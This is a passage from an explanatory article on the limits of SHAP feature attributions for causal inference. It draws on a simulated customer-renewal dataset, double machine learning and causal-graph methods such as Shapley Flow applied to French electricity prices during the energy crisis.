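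The theorem covers SHAP and every other attribution method that satisfies efficiency and, in a model without interactions, gives each feature the attribution it would get alone. It also assumes that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with continuous, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. The proof works by keeping the model fixed near the case and adjusting it elsewhere until the SHAP value equals any chosen number.

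Tree ensembles produce step functions, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but trees A, B and C show that the same construction works with steps. More importantly, the theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and SHAP values might be less misleading for the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues first considered simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a case at x = 1 and a certain range of background data, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, within 10% of the feature's range. Another was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP performed close to random guessing in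 almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the model at the case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. None of these models were trees, so the error rates for XGBoost or LightGBM could be quite different.

This kind of inference appears in published research. Ruishan Liu, Shemra Rizzo and others studied the eligibility rules for cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some rules had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as a conclusion that doesn't necessarily follow from the Shapley values.

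In a linear model, SHAP values show how the output responds to each feature. For extremely small changes to the inputs, the slope at the case being explained is a reliable guide to the response, but this doesn't help with tree models, whose slope is zero except at the steps. The most general method is to change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Their calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

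For a single feature in a tree ensemble, the check is exact and takes much less computation. If the other features are held fixed, the forecast can change only at the thresholds where some tree splits on that feature. If the ensemble has 300 different thresholds for temperature, 301 forecasts are enough to show what the model would predict at every possible temperature.

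## Subscription renewals and the step from prediction to advice

Rerunning a model with one input changed shows how its forecast would respond, but a company that wants to keep its customers needs to know how the customers would respond. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues work through an example in which the two responses are very different. They wrote the program that generates the customers, so they know each feature's true effect.

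### Ten thousand invented customers

The program creates 10,000 customers whose subscriptions are due for renewal. The company records eight features for each: discount, ad spend, monthly usage (the share of days on which the customer used the product), time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the company, sales calls and the state of the regional economy. Product need (how strongly the customer feels they need the product) and bugs faced (the number of bugs the customer ran into, reported or not) also matter, but the company can't see them.

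A formula adds up the influences on each customer's log-odds of renewal, and a random draw then decides whether the customer renews. Multiplying out the numbers in the code gives the direct effects.

| Change | Direct effect on log-odds of renewal |
|---|---|
| Product need higher by 1 (about one standard deviation) | +1.26 |
| Economy from worst to best | +0.70 |
| Monthly usage from no days to every day | +0.56 |
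| Discount from 0 to 50% | +0.175 |
| One more interaction | +0.105 |
| One more sales call | +0.035 |
| One more bug faced | −0.0175 |
| One more bug reported | 0 |
| More ad spend | 0 |

Dillon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the eight recorded features. They limited each tree to a depth of two splits and stopped training when the forecasts for a held-out quarter of the customers no longer improved. In the bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, discount, ad spend and bugs reported have the longest bars. But according to the formula, ad spend and bugs reported have no effect on renewal, and discount has very little.

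### Tracing the errors in the causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Here the graph follows from the program, but in practice an analyst has to draw it from knowledge of the business. A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome, which makes them correlated even if the feature has no effect on the outcome.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect | Reason |
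|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, higher forecast | None | Hidden confounder |
| Discount | Larger discount, lower forecast | Slightly positive | Hidden confounder |
| Ad spend | More spending, higher forecast | None | Observed confounders |
| Sales calls | Forecast rises too little | Positive | Intermediate variable |
| Economy | Better economy, higher forecast | Positive | Independent, so no error |

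For bug reports, the graph contains the path bugs reported ← product need → renewal, but no arrow from bug reports to renewal. Customers who need the product more report a larger share of the bugs they face. In the code, a customer who faces exactly one bug reports it only if their product need is above zero, so customers who report that bug have a need about 1.6 units higher on average than those who don't. That difference multiplies their odds of renewing by about 7.5, while the bug itself lowers the odds by less than 2%. XGBoost has no column for product need, so it uses bug reports as a sign of it, which improves its forecasts.

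Customer need also confounds the effect of discounts, but in the opposite direction, because sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Customers with a need of −1 get an average discount of 31%, compared with 19% for those with a need of +1. The extra 12 percentage points raise the log-odds of renewal by 0.04, but the lower need reduces them by 2.5. This error is more dangerous than the one about bug reports because people are more likely to believe that discounts don't work than that adding bugs would help.

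Advertising also looks effective, although here the company has recorded both confounders. The program sets ad spend at 90% to 99% of monthly usage, then adds 1 if the last upgrade was less than two units of time ago and another 1 if it was less than one unit ago. An ad spend of 2.5 therefore means that the upgrade was very recent and that usage is between about 51% and 56%. Both usage and recent upgrades increase renewals. XGBoost tends to build simple models, and with only two questions per tree, one question about ad spend can replace separate questions about usage and upgrades. The resulting plot looks normal, so the company might discover the mistake only after spending more on advertising.

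The SHAP plot understates the effect of sales calls. One more call directly adds only 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal. It also counts as an interaction, which adds 0.105, and raises product need by 0.1, which adds about 0.126. The total is about 0.27, so each call multiplies the odds of renewal by about 1.3. Interactions are an intermediate variable between sales calls and renewal, so a model that includes both features divides the effect between them, with most of it going to interactions.

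Dillon and colleagues therefore trained another model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP plot matched the true effect much more closely. Removing only the interactions column would not be quite enough, because discount, usage and bug reports all depend on product need, which the calls also raise. The one-feature model works because the program assigns sales calls at random. If real sales staff called the customers they were most afraid of losing, the same model could make the calls look harmful. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) draws the direct and total effects as separate curves, which can differ in shape as well as size.

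The economy is the only one of the five features whose effect the model gets right. Its only arrow in the graph goes to renewal. No other variable, recorded or hidden, influences it or carries the same information, so XGBoost can't substitute another feature for it and no confounder distorts its estimated effect.

A different version of SHAP would not correct these errors. Interventional SHAP intervenes only on the numbers entered into the model, as Janzing and colleagues stressed, and this model raises its forecast when someone enters more bug reports. Observational SHAP doesn't remove confounding either. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compared both versions with a known causal process and found that both misrepresented it. Observational SHAP came closer in that example, but it can also give a feature credit that belongs to its causes.

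### Three claims about one customer

A SHAP plot of the renewal model can lead people to make three different claims about a feature:

- The feature moved the model's output.
- The feature helps to predict the outcome.
- Changing the feature would change the outcome.

Zhao and Hastie's *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019) describes three notions of importance that correspond to these claims. Each claim needs different evidence. SHAP values support the claim about the model's output. To test whether a feature helps prediction, an analyst can shuffle its column and measure how much accuracy falls. The claim about changing the outcome needs an experiment or a set of causal assumptions. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses grades to estimate how long students studied. The estimate may be good, but giving a student a few extra points won't change how long that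 student studied.

Suppose a customer due for renewal has a 40% discount, and the model gives the discount a SHAP value of −0.5. The discount did lower this customer's forecast, and customers with large discounts do renew less often, which helps the finance department predict revenue. But reducing this customer's discount to 10% would lower the true log-odds of renewal by about 0.1, so a 50% chance of renewing would fall to about 47%. A manager might still conclude that a smaller discount would make the customer more likely to renew, because the wording changes very little from "the discount lowered the forecast" to "discounts lower renewals" to "offer a smaller discount".

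Published work on customer churn, meaning customers leaving, also moves from prediction to advice. Gaddamwar (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications*, explains a logistic regression's forecast that one telephone subscriber has a 0.941 probability of leaving. The short time the subscriber has been a customer contributes most to the forecast, followed by their month-to-month contract. According to the paper, the waterfall plot makes the case for a contract-upgrade offer "immediately apparent".

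The plot shows only that the contract raised the forecast. In the data, about 43% of month-to-month subscribers left, compared with 3% of those on two-year contracts. Longer contracts probably keep some people from leaving, but people who already expect to stay are more likely to sign one. Gaddamwar is more cautious about payment method, interpreting payment by electronic check as a sign of low engagement. About 45% of subscribers who paid that way left, compared with 15% of those who paid automatically by credit card. SHAP values alone can't justify treating the contract as a cause and the payment method as a sign. The proposed system would record the results of each campaign, which could settle this if some similar customers received no offer.

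In *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention*, Ekanayake and De Alwis (2025) used XGBoost to study an online retailer. They found that complaints raised the forecast risk of leaving and larger cashback amounts lowered it. They recommend better rewards and say that prioritising complaints "should yield immediate results". That may well be true, but the study didn't test it. Loyal customers may collect more cashback simply because they buy more.

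*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or a similar method called LIME. It found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the real relationship between features and outcomes. The share was 16.1% among papers in leading journals. A paper can do this without recommending a change, but most recommendations of this kind depend on reading the explanations this way.

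Some researchers instead choose an action by changing a customer's inputs and rerunning the churn model. *CARRE* (2026) found that these actions could differ from those suggested by the most important features, and questioned using SHAP to direct retention campaigns. But the paper acknowledges that the reductions in risk it reports are also changes in a model's forecast. This method could recommend more advertising if applied to the renewal model, because that model's forecast rises with ad spend.

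A prediction can also stop being reliable when people act on it. Zhao and Hastie recall a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the better treatment lowered their risk. The pattern was useful for prediction while the policy continued, but a hospital that used the model to send asthma patients home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

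### Double machine learning

Since the company recorded both confounders of ad spend, it can estimate the effect of advertising from the data it already has. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, a method that removes the influence of the other features from both ad spend and renewal before comparing them. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders, and subtract its prediction from each customer's actual ad spend.
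2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its prediction from the actual result, which is 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a line that predicts the renewal remainders from the ad spend remainders. Its slope is the estimated effect of ad spend.

For example, suppose the first model predicts an ad spend of 0.50 for a customer, but the company spent 0.53. The second model gives the customer a 40% chance of renewing, and the customer renews. The remainders are +0.03 and +0.60. One customer proves nothing, but if advertising works, customers with more ad spend than expected should renew more often than expected. Writing D for ad spend, Y for renewal and hats for the predictions, the slope is

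θ = Σ (D − D̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (D − D̂)²

where both sums run over all customers.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains why adjusting renewal alone isn't enough. Machine-learning models keep their predictions simple to avoid fitting noise, so some influence of usage would remain in the renewal remainders. Unadjusted ad spend also varies with usage, so the slope would wrongly attribute that influence to ad spend. Adjusting both renewal and ad spend makes the bias depend mainly on the product of the two models' errors, so a small error in either model has little effect on the slope.

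The method also requires predicting each customer's result with a model that was not trained on it, because a model may partly memorise the results it was trained on, which distorts the remainder. Analysts therefore split the customers into groups and predict each group's results with models trained on the other groups, a procedure called cross-fitting.

When Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other features, the method correctly found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (p = 0.85). According to the causal graph, controlling for usage and the last upgrade would have been enough. An analyst without the graph could look for features that carry much the same information about renewal as ad spend. A tree diagram beside the bars of the SHAP bar chart can show these features, which in this case are usage and the last upgrade.

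The p-value doesn't prove that advertising has no effect. Once usage and upgrades are known, ad spend varies by at most 0.045 in either direction. Even if the models in the first two steps were perfect, the standard error of the slope would be nearly 30 percentage points of renewal per unit of ad spend. A company with data like these could easily miss an effect large enough to be profitable.

Results can also depend on which machine-learning models the analyst uses in the first two steps. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on the online labour market MTurk, and found that different reasonable choices of model led to substantially different conclusions. They recommend trying several models. They also stress that the method can't replace the assumptions that connect the data to a causal effect, including the assumption that the data contain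 all the confounders.

### Why discounts need an experiment

That assumption fails for discounts. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate their effect, controlling for every other recorded feature, and got a large negative estimate. The true effect is slightly positive.

Adjusting for the recorded features accounts for product need only as far as those features reveal it. Among customers with the same usage, bug reports and other records, those with less need still tend to get larger discounts and renew less often. The remainders for discount and renewal therefore move in opposite directions. Data from more customers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias, because product need would still be unrecorded.

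If the company instead assigned discounts at random, product need would no longer influence who gets a large one, so the graph would have no arrow from product need to discount. Customers with large and small discounts would then have the same need on average, even though nobody had measured it, and any difference in renewals beyond chance would be an effect of the discount.

An experiment can still need many customers when the effect is small. In this simulation, about 30% of customers renew, and raising everyone's discount by 10 percentage points would raise the renewal rate by only about 0.6 points. A company would need roughly 200,000 customers for an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing no discount with a 50% discount would require fewer than 10,000.

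Natural experiments use variation that has nothing to do with the hidden confounder. For example, a company might automatically give a discount to every customer who spends more than $5,000 a month. Customers just above and just below that threshold should have a similar need for the product, but only one group gets the discount. If a new discount reaches different regions at different times, the company can compare how renewals change in each region. It can also send a random selection of customers an email encouraging them to try a feature, then use the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of trying it. This works only if the email affects renewal solely by getting people to try the feature.

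### When a SHAP plot matches a causal effect

The economy feature shows that a SHAP plot can be right about a cause. Zhao and Hastie work out the conditions for a close relative of SHAP, the partial dependence plot, which averages the model's outputs with one feature set to x in every case and the others unchanged. Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for estimating a causal effect, has the same form:

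E[Y | do(X₁ = x)] = E[ E(Y | X₁ = x, X₂) ]

The left side is the average outcome if someone set the feature X₁ to x. The inner term on the right is the average outcome among cases with X₁ = x and particular values of the other features, X₂. The outer average runs over the values of X₂ in the whole population. A perfectly trained model outputs the inner term, so its partial dependence plot would show the causal effect, provided X₂ contains the right features.

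The connection to SHAP is simple if the model has no interactions. A feature's interventional SHAP value is then its partial dependence minus the base value, so the same conditions apply to a SHAP dependence plot. (For a classifier, the match is exact only if SHAP explains probabilities instead of log-odds.) There are four conditions:

- The other features in the model must block every back-door path, meaning every route through the graph that starts with an arrow into the feature and connects it to the outcome. Discounts and bug reports fail because of product need.
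- None of the other features may be a consequence of the feature. Sales calls fail because of interactions.
- The data must contain cases with different values of the feature for each combination of the other features. This condition is called overlap.
- The model must have learned the real relationship between the features and the outcome.

Ad spend meets the first two conditions but not the third. Every customer in the data with high ad spend also upgraded recently, so XGBoost can't learn what would happen if the company advertised heavily to a customer who hasn't recently upgraded. Its forecast for that case depends on which feature it happened to use, so the model can forecast accurately for real customers and still get the causal effect wrong.

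Zhao and Hastie apply the conditions to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't influence any other feature in the data, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block every back-door path. In three kinds of tree ensemble, predicted prices hardly changed until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then dropped. Even with these assumptions stated, they leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

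Features randomised in an experiment meet the back-door condition by design. If the company randomised its discounts and trained a new model on the results, the SHAP plot for discount could show the discount's real effect on renewals, as long as none of the model's other features were consequences of the discount.

Dillon and colleagues advise including a feature when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can create an effect that doesn't exist, while an unnecessary control more often hides or divides a real one. The exception is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Bug reports are a collider because they depend on both bugs faced and product need. Someone who faced one bug and reported it has a need above zero, while someone who faced three and reported one has a need below zero. Among customers with one report, facing more bugs is therefore a sign of lower need. Heavy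 users face more bugs, so including bug reports can distort the apparent effect of usage.

In *cc-Shapley* (2026), Martin and Haufe give an example in which this kind of bias makes a feature with no bearing on diabetes risk look important. When they used causal information to remove the bias, some associations in their synthetic and real datasets disappeared or changed sign.

### Recent comparisons with known effects

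The renewal example is a single simulation designed to show these errors. Other researchers have since compared SHAP values with known effects in a wider range of data.

Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, simulated 100,000 people from birth to their sixteenth birthday, using patterns from a Danish study of childhood adversity. Twelve fixed rules determined who became ill. One required at least one loss, such as a death in the family, in the first two years of life. The team trained logistic regression, XGBoost and four kinds of neural network. SHAP values often failed to match the rules, even when the forecasts were excellent.

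*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured how closely several methods tracked the exact effect of changing each feature in simulated data. For features at the start of a causal chain, observational SHAP did considerably worse than methods that use a causal graph. Sales calls are such a feature in the renewal data. A company deciding what to change would often want to start with features like these.

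Even if an action works, SHAP values for the outcome don't show whom it helps most. Gaddamwar cites earlier research on "persuadable" customers, who would leave if the company did nothing but would stay if it made them an offer. They aren't necessarily the customers most likely to leave. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, compared the features that predict an outcome with those that explain differences in an action's effect, using data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that explained differences in the bonus's estimated effect.

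The estimates behind such rankings can be unstable. With another dataset, they estimated how much eligibility for a workplace pension plan increased a typical household's financial assets. Over five runs that differed only in random seed, the estimate averaged $7,218, with a standard deviation of $1,821.

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. The outcomes depended only on features given to the models, so there were no hidden confounders. To test direction, they changed one feature at a time and checked whether its SHAP value and the true outcome moved the same way. They also compared the ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value with the ranking from the true formula. SHAP did well on average, but in the worst datasets the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.5, mainly because of correlated features. Higher accuracy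 helped but did not guarantee a reliable ranking. In one dataset, models with nearly the same accuracy ranked the same feature anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20.

That disagreement can serve as a warning. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained ten models with similar accuracy and measured how well their SHAP rankings agreed. Across the datasets, agreement between the models had a correlation of 0.79 with how closely the rankings matched the truth, but only 0.33 with whether SHAP got the directions right. An analyst can run this check without knowing the true effects. But it would probably miss the errors about bug reports and discounts, because the renewal data doesn't include product need, so ten accurate models could all make the same mistake.

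## French electricity prices and attributions that follow a causal graph

Dillon and colleagues generated the customers in the renewal example with a program, so they knew the correct causal graph. People who study a real market have to propose a graph and defend it. Schreyer, Tausendfreund and colleagues did this for French and Spanish electricity prices from 2018 to 2023 in *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They studied day-ahead prices, which an auction sets for each hour of the next day.

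French electricity prices rose almost fourfold during the energy crisis that accompanied Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Few places in Europe saw such a large relative increase, even though France generates little of its electricity from gas. Nuclear plants supplied more than 65% of its electricity before the crisis, but in summer 2022 about half of them were out of service because of delayed maintenance, corrosion or a lack of cooling water. Losing so much supply should raise prices, but in data from ordinary years, lower nuclear output seems to reduce them.

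### Why prices seem to rise with nuclear supply

Between April 2018 and April 2020, French electricity prices tended to be higher in hours when more nuclear capacity was available, because plant operators schedule maintenance for summer, when a reactor's output is worth least. Electric heating is common in France, so both load (the demand for electricity) and prices are highest in winter. Expected load is therefore a confounder, since it influences both nuclear availability and, through actual load, the price.

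Schreyer and colleagues sorted the hours into four groups by load. In every group, prices were lower when more nuclear capacity was available. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Four invented hours, with prices per megawatt-hour (MWh), illustrate how it arises.

| | Less nuclear capacity | More nuclear capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Low load | 35 GW, €40 | 40 GW, €36 |
| High load | 50 GW, €60 | 55 GW, €56 |

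In each row, the price is €4 lower with 5 GW more capacity. Across all four hours, however, the two hours with the most capacity have the highest prices. Net exports (exports minus imports) show the same reversal. They seemed to be lower when France had more nuclear power, but within each load group they were higher.

A price model that used nuclear availability without load or season would probably learn the wrong sign for its effect on prices, and its SHAP values would accurately reflect what it had learned. Grouping by load solves the problem as long as expected load affects prices only through actual load. If an expected cold spell also made hydropower operators hold back water, for example, some confounding would remain.

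### A causal graph for the market

The graph that Schreyer and colleagues drew starts with calendar variables, such as the year and the hour, and weather variables, such as air temperature and river flow. It ends with the outcome, either price or net exports. The intermediate variables are load, wind and solar generation, nuclear availability and run-of-river hydropower, which uses a river's flow without a large reservoir. For example, air temperature has an arrow to load, and river flow has arrows to hydropower and to nuclear availability, because reactors need cooling water. Gas prices, carbon emission prices and conditions in neighbouring countries also have arrows to the outcome. Schreyer and colleagues chose the arrows using knowledge of the market rather than a statistical search.

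The graph becomes a structural causal model when every variable with arrows into it gets an equation. In the linear version, this is

Xᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼ Xⱼ + Uᵢ

where the sum runs over the variables with arrows into Xᵢ, and Uᵢ stands for influences that the data do not include. If the graph is right, cᵢⱼ is the change in Xᵢ that would follow from raising Xⱼ by one unit with the other direct causes held fixed.

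Schreyer and colleagues dated the start of the crisis to 1 October 2021. To explain the crisis, they multiplied each coefficient by the change in its variable's average after that date. R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the equation accounts for.

| Outcome | R² | Largest contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|
| French price | 0.92 | Gas price, more than +€110 per MWh |
| Spanish price | 0.91 | Gas price, more than +€65 per MWh |
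| French net exports | 0.83 | Nuclear availability, −5.6 GW |

Interventional SHAP for the linear model would give gas the same €110, averaged over the crisis hours, with the earlier hours as background data. In the causal model, the coefficient is also interpreted as a real effect. That interpretation depends on the graph, and an R² of 0.92 can't establish that it is correct.

Nuclear availability ranked second for the French price, far behind gas, but it accounted for most of the fall in net exports. In 2022, France became a net importer of electricity after decades as a net exporter. The auction accepts the cheapest plants first, and the last plant needed sets the price for everyone. Schreyer and colleagues link the two results by explaining that, with fewer reactors running, gas plants in France and its neighbours set the French price more often, just as gas became extremely expensive.

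This explanation is convincing, but it describes an interaction, in which losing nuclear capacity makes the price more sensitive to gas. The linear price equation can't show that interaction because it only adds separate effects. The export results and the way the auction works support the explanation.

A contribution near zero can mean that a variable barely changed, even if changing it would have a considerable effect. French nuclear availability was the second most important influence on the change in Spanish prices, whereas Spanish nuclear availability contributed little to the change in French prices, even though the coefficients were of similar size. Spain has much less nuclear capacity than France and did not lose a comparable share of it.

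### How Shapley Flow credits arrows

Schreyer and colleagues also trained XGBoost models, which can learn nonlinear relationships and interactions. One model predicts the outcome, and each other variable with arrows into it has its own model. To explain the models together, they used Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020), which assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph.

The price model takes load as an input but not air temperature, so interventional SHAP attributes none of the forecast to temperature, however strongly temperature affects load.

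Suppose the reference hour has a temperature of 10°C, a load of 55 GW and a forecast price of €50. Each degree the temperature drops adds 2 GW to the load, and each gigawatt of load adds €2 to the forecast. In the hour to explain, the temperature is 0°C and the load is 78 GW, which is 23 GW above the reference. The colder weather accounts for 20 GW of that increase, so the other 3 GW must come from something else, perhaps a big football match on television. The forecast is 50 + 2 × 23 = €96, which is €46 above the reference.

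| | Interventional SHAP | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature → load | 0 | +40 |
| Other influences → load | 0 | +6 |
| Load → price | +46 | +46 |

In the Shapley Flow column, credits of 40 and 6 flow into load, and the same 46 flows from load to the price. Adding all three numbers would count the cold weather twice. The credits on the arrows crossed by any cut that separates the starting variables from the forecast add up to the full difference. Here one cut crosses the two arrows into load, and another crosses the arrow out of it.

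In Shapley Flow, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg attach an extra source to each variable for the part that its causes do not explain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that Shapley Flow gives this part no credit, and they propose another method that credits arrows. Their objection applies if an analyst leaves out the extra sources, in which case the 6 in the row for other influences would not be credited to anything.

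Real graphs have branches, so the order of the steps can matter. The algorithm starts with every variable at its reference value. It sends a source's new value along one arrow, recalculates the variable at the other end and continues until it reaches the forecast. It credits every arrow on that path with the resulting change in the forecast. It then returns to the last branching point and takes the next arrow, and continues in this way until it has followed every path. The algorithm repeats the whole process with the arrows in other orders and averages the results.

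Suppose a drought lowers river flow, which cuts both hydropower and nuclear output. Losing only the hydropower would raise the price by €5, losing only the nuclear output by €10, and losing both by €25. Shapley Flow gives the hydropower path €5 if it takes that path first and €15 if it takes it second, for an average of €10. The nuclear path gets €15 by the same calculation. In the graph, the whole €25 starts with the river, but Shapley Flow still splits the €10 interaction equally between the two paths, as ordinary SHAP does.

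This takes a lot of computation. For each model, Schreyer and colleagues explained 1,000 hours using 96 reference hours and 750 random orders of the arrows, which required 72 million passes through the graph.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where it recovered both direct and indirect effects without error. Interventional SHAP recovered only the direct effects. They derived the correct answers from the same graph that Shapley Flow used, so the test checks the arithmetic but not whether the graph is true.

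They also explained mortality forecasts from NHANES data. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, interventional SHAP gave age +0.10. Shapley Flow gave it +0.16 in total, because age also acts through blood pressure. Observational SHAP gave −0.26, as if being older protected this person. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so once that level was known, adding their actual age lowered the expected risk.

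### Direct and indirect effects in France

In the XGBoost model of French prices, gas had the largest direct effect, followed by load and nuclear availability. For net exports, load and nuclear availability had the largest direct effects. These results agree with the linear models. The direct effects were mostly close to linear, but the indirect effects were not.

Air temperature affects the price through load. Up to about 10°C, warmer weather lowers the price because people need less heating. Between 10°C and 20°C, temperature makes little difference, and above 20°C the price starts to rise again, probably because of air conditioning. A linear equation has only one slope for temperature, so it can't represent this pattern.

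River flow affects the price through run-of-river hydropower and nuclear availability. More water lowers the price through hydropower until the flow reaches about 500 cubic metres per second, after which more water has little effect. River flow affects the price through nuclear availability only when it is so low that reactors have to reduce their output. This is rare, but the effects are about as large as those through hydropower. Interventional SHAP for the price model would have credited hydropower and nuclear availability without showing that a drought could reduce both.

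Credit given to a calendar variable needs more careful interpretation. Much of the credit that flows through nuclear availability starts with the calendar variables, including the year. The year probably stands in for the corrosion that closed many reactors, which is not in the data. Because the year itself doesn't cause corrosion, the arrow from the calendar to nuclear availability is of little use for decisions about reactor maintenance.

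### What if nuclear capacity had been higher?

Schreyer and colleagues used the XGBoost price models to estimate what prices would have been under different conditions. They changed one input, left the others as they were, and ran the model again.

| Scenario | Period | Average forecast, actual input | Average forecast, changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain without its cap on gas prices | 15 June 2022 to 28 February 2023 | €123.92 | €195.62 |
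| France with 10 GW more nuclear capacity | 2022 | €278.28 | €247.10 |

According to the model, the Spanish cap lowered the average electricity price by €71.70, or about 37%. Other researchers had recalculated the market's supply curves and estimated a reduction of €67.61, which is good independent support for the model's estimate.

The extra French nuclear capacity would have lowered the average price by €31.18, or about 11%. The reduction would have been largest between July and September, when availability sometimes fell below 30 GW. During most of the year, gas plants and imports would still have set the price in many hours.

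The French figure has no comparable check, and it covers only the direct effect of nuclear availability on price. Another 10 GW for a whole year would also have saved gas, left more water in reservoirs and reduced France's demand for imports. The scenario holds all of these constant, so the true effect could well be larger. The scenario also requires combinations such as ample nuclear capacity in summer with extremely expensive gas. Schreyer and colleagues checked that the training data contained similar values of each changed input, but this doesn't guarantee that those values occurred together.

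### Comparison with other SHAP studies of electricity prices

*Understanding electricity prices beyond the merit order principle using explainable AI* (Trebbien, Rydin Gorjão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study involving four of the same researchers, applied SHAP without a causal graph to a LightGBM model of German prices from 2017 to 2019. The model had an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for a simple benchmark based on load minus wind and solar generation. Load, wind and solar had the highest mean absolute SHAP values, while oil ranked fourth and gas only sixth.

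The lower rank of gas is consistent with the French results because mean absolute SHAP values depend on how much a feature varies. Gas prices moved far less before the crisis than during it, when they peaked at €330 per MWh.

Trebbien and colleagues were more cautious about inferring causes. In their SHAP plot, higher exports went with higher prices, but they argued that supply and demand in the two countries drove both. The European auction also sets prices and cross-border trade at the same time. The later study avoids this problem by treating net exports as a separate outcome instead of an input to the price model.

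They also suspected that the model used fuel prices to identify periods when electricity had been unusually cheap or expensive. This concern applies to the French study too, because gas was extremely expensive mainly during the crisis and its coefficient could include the effects of other things that happened then. The close agreement on the Spanish cap is somewhat reassuring, although it concerns a different country and only part of the crisis.

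Pesenti and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Analysing drivers and interdependencies in European electricity markets using XAI*, used neural networks and SHAP, again without a causal graph, to study 39 European price zones from 2023 to 2025. They also found that gas was a consistent driver of prices and neighbouring countries had a strong influence. Solar power ranked higher than its 10% share of generation would suggest. Their inputs include how much electricity each type of plant generated, and without a causal graph they did not have to specify whether gas generation affects prices or prices affect gas generation. Gas plants run more when prices are high, so part of the credit to gas generation may reflect the effect of prices on output.

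### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses causal knowledge but still gives each feature a single number. It starts from observational SHAP and averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the chain, temperature always comes before load, so temperature gets +40 and load gets the remaining +6. The method doesn't need a full causal graph. For a model that predicts income from census data, the paper only puts age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict features such as occupation and working hours. Putting an effect before its cause instead measures what the cause adds once the effect is known. In simulated university admissions, the paper puts the applicant's department before gender,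 and gender then got credit only in the dataset where men had an unrecorded advantage through referrals. The drawback of putting causes first is that a cause can get nearly all the credit, leaving little for its effect. Someone who saw only +6 for load might not realise that the price model uses load directly and doesn't use temperature at all.

### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) keeps all the orders and instead changes the value function to the expected output if someone set the known features to their values and the effects passed along the arrows to the unknown ones. Setting the temperature to 0°C raises the expected forecast by 40, while setting the load to 78 GW raises it by 46 and doesn't affect the temperature. Averaging the two orders gives temperature +20 and load +26. The method can also split each value into a direct and an indirect part, and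 here temperature's 20 is all indirect. Heskes and colleagues applied it to an XGBoost model of bike rentals on two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C, one in October and one in December. Interventional SHAP explained both forecasts almost identically, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, since 13°C is mild for December and cool for October. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg object that a feature can lose credit just because one of its causes is also included as a feature, as load does when its value falls from 46 to 26. Shapley Flow avoids this by reporting the 40 and the 46 on separate arrows, but its plots are harder to read, and the one for French prices shows only the 25 most important arrows.

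### If the graph is wrong

All three methods take the graph as given. Heskes and colleagues show how much the attributions depend on the graph by comparing four causal explanations for the same correlation between two features. Applied to the chain with the same data and price model, their formulas give temperature the following credit and load the rest of the 46.

| Assumed relation | Causal Shapley value | Asymmetric Shapley value |
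|---|---|---|
| Temperature influences load | +20 | +40 |
| Load influences temperature | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden variable influences both | 0 | +20 |
| Each influences the other | +20 | +20 |

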